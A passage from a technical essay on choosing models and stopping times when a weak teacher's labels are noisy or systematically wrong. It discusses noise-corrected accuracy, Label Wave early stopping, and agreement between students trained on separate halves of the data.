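For an email whose correct answer is "no", the label is "no" 60% of the time. A "no" answer then earns 0.6 × 1.67 = 1 on average, and a "yes" answer earns 0.6 × (−0.67) + 0.4 × 1 = 0. The two students get corrected scores of 90% and 92%, which puts them in the right order. If both classes have the same flip rate, the correction only rescales the scores and cannot change their order.

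The correction uses the number of errors in each class but not which examples are mislabelled, so it does not help with systematic errors. Suppose the 70% teacher is equally accurate on both classes. The corrected accuracy is then (measured accuracy − 0.3)/0.4, which is 100% for a perfect predictor and 175% for an exact copy of the teacher. An impossible score like this at least shows that the errors are not random.

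The flip rates must also be estimated. Nikolaou does this without true labels by comparing the noisy labels with the majority answer of many trained candidates. If all the candidates had copied the teacher's mistakes, the majority would match the teacher's labels and the estimated flip rates would be close to zero.

### Watching the student's predictions during training

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) introduces a method called Label Wave. After each pass through the data, the researchers count the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous pass. They average this count over several passes and stop training when the average reaches its first minimum. In their experiments, the count fell while the network learned the general pattern. It rose when the network began to fit wrong labels, because fitting them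 also disrupted its predictions for correctly labelled images.

The chosen network's accuracy was always within one percentage point of the highest accuracy reported during training, across noise rates from 10% to 80%, several architectures and some labels from real annotators. In two settings its reported accuracy is above that maximum, which is impossible if both figures come from the same runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

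Label Wave also leaves more data for training. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random noise, it reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% when Yuan and colleagues set aside 5% of the data for validation and 77.4% when they set aside 30%.

These experiments did not use a weak model as the teacher. A student that learns a consistent mistake along with the rest of the task may show no rise in changed predictions. The timing is also a problem when fine-tuning takes only one pass. In the reward-modelling experiment of Burns and colleagues, for example, students lost accuracy before the pass was over. One could count changes on a fixed set of inputs at shorter intervals, but that would need to be tested separately.

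### Agreement between independently trained students

Nikolaou picks the candidate whose predictions depend least on the particular training sample (the expressed information introduced earlier). To estimate this dependence from one dataset, Nikolaou splits the data in half, trains a copy of each candidate on each half, and measures how much the two copies disagree on unlabelled inputs.

This can work because the label errors in one half are independent of those in the other. Suppose a candidate's most common answer is always right, but each trained copy departs from it on a random 10% of inputs. Two copies then disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of inputs. If another candidate's copies each depart on 2%, they disagree on only about 4%. The candidate with less disagreement is therefore also the more accurate one.

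The halves must not overlap. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation trains five models, each on a different four-fifths of the data, so any one wrong label is in the training data of four of them. Those four may all make the same mistake because of it, which hides the effect of the noise.

Nikolaou tested the method on 15 datasets of at most 2,000 examples, with three kinds of label noise and five random repetitions, giving 225 cases. The six candidates, including a decision tree, a random forest and a small neural network, were all flexible enough to fit nearly every label. Regret is the chosen candidate's error on clean test data minus the best candidate's, in percentage points. Compute is relative to holdout validation, which trains on 80% of the data and scores on the rest.

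| Method | Equal flip rates | Class-dependent noise | Input-dependent noise | Average regret | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout validation | 0.83 | 2.18 | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.68 | 1.73 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 4.99 |
| Agreement, two separate halves | 0.22 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Agreement, five overlapping folds | 0.25 | 2.29 | 0.48 | 1.01 | 5.05 |

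Choosing by agreement between separate halves gave 60% less regret than holdout validation, a reduction of 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). It matched five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation. A random choice would have had a regret of 8.5 points, so all the methods did fairly well.

The results are less encouraging for choosing a penalty or a stopping time. A student with a very large penalty, or one that has hardly trained, gives nearly the same answers whatever data it is trained on, so copies trained on different data agree almost perfectly. When Nikolaou expanded the set to 19 candidates by adding more heavily regularised and simpler ones, the regret of the two-halves method rose to 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation and 1.5 for a noise-corrected version of cross-validation.

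Keeping only candidates that fit the training labels did not solve this, because the filter removed the best candidate in 85% of cases. That candidate was usually a regularised one that left wrong labels unfitted. Also penalising candidates whose usual answers differed from the majority of all candidates worked better, reducing the regret to 2.2 points. Nikolaou has not tested the method on large networks or as a signal for early stopping.

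### Why students of the same teacher agree

Agreement also fails when labels flip more often in one direction. With the clerk who flips only "no" labels, "yes" becomes the most common label wherever its true probability is above about 17%, instead of 50%. Every candidate learns this shifted boundary, so their copies give the same wrong answers. Nikolaou points out that neither a majority vote among the candidates nor validation on equally noisy labels can detect this shared error. The error may explain why the two-halves method did worse than five-fold cross-validation under class-dependent noise.

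A teacher that makes systematic errors is a more extreme case. Two students trained on separate halves of its labels both learn its refund rule, so they give the same wrong answers to new thank-you messages. Splitting the data makes the random errors in the two halves independent, but the systematic errors are still shared because the same teacher labelled both halves.

Training each candidate method on two halves of the data and choosing the one whose two students agree most can favour the worst candidate. If the teacher is 70% accurate, two students that copy it exactly never disagree, but both are wrong on 30% of inputs. Suppose two early-stopped students each follow all the teacher's correct answers and copy a different random 40% of its mistakes. Each is 88% accurate, but they disagree on 0.3 × 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 14% of inputs.

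Students of different teachers would disagree where only one student had learned its teacher's mistake, so comparing them could expose some systematic errors. But the students would still share any mistake their teachers have in common, and Goel and colleagues found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

The measure that Xue and colleagues derived from the two models' features needs neither labels nor agreement between students. They tested it by keeping the student fixed and changing the teacher. The molecular tasks used 150 small transformers, and the text tasks used 22 embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers) and 28 small language models. The measure could therefore help to choose a teacher, but these experiments did not test whether it could help to choose a stopping time.
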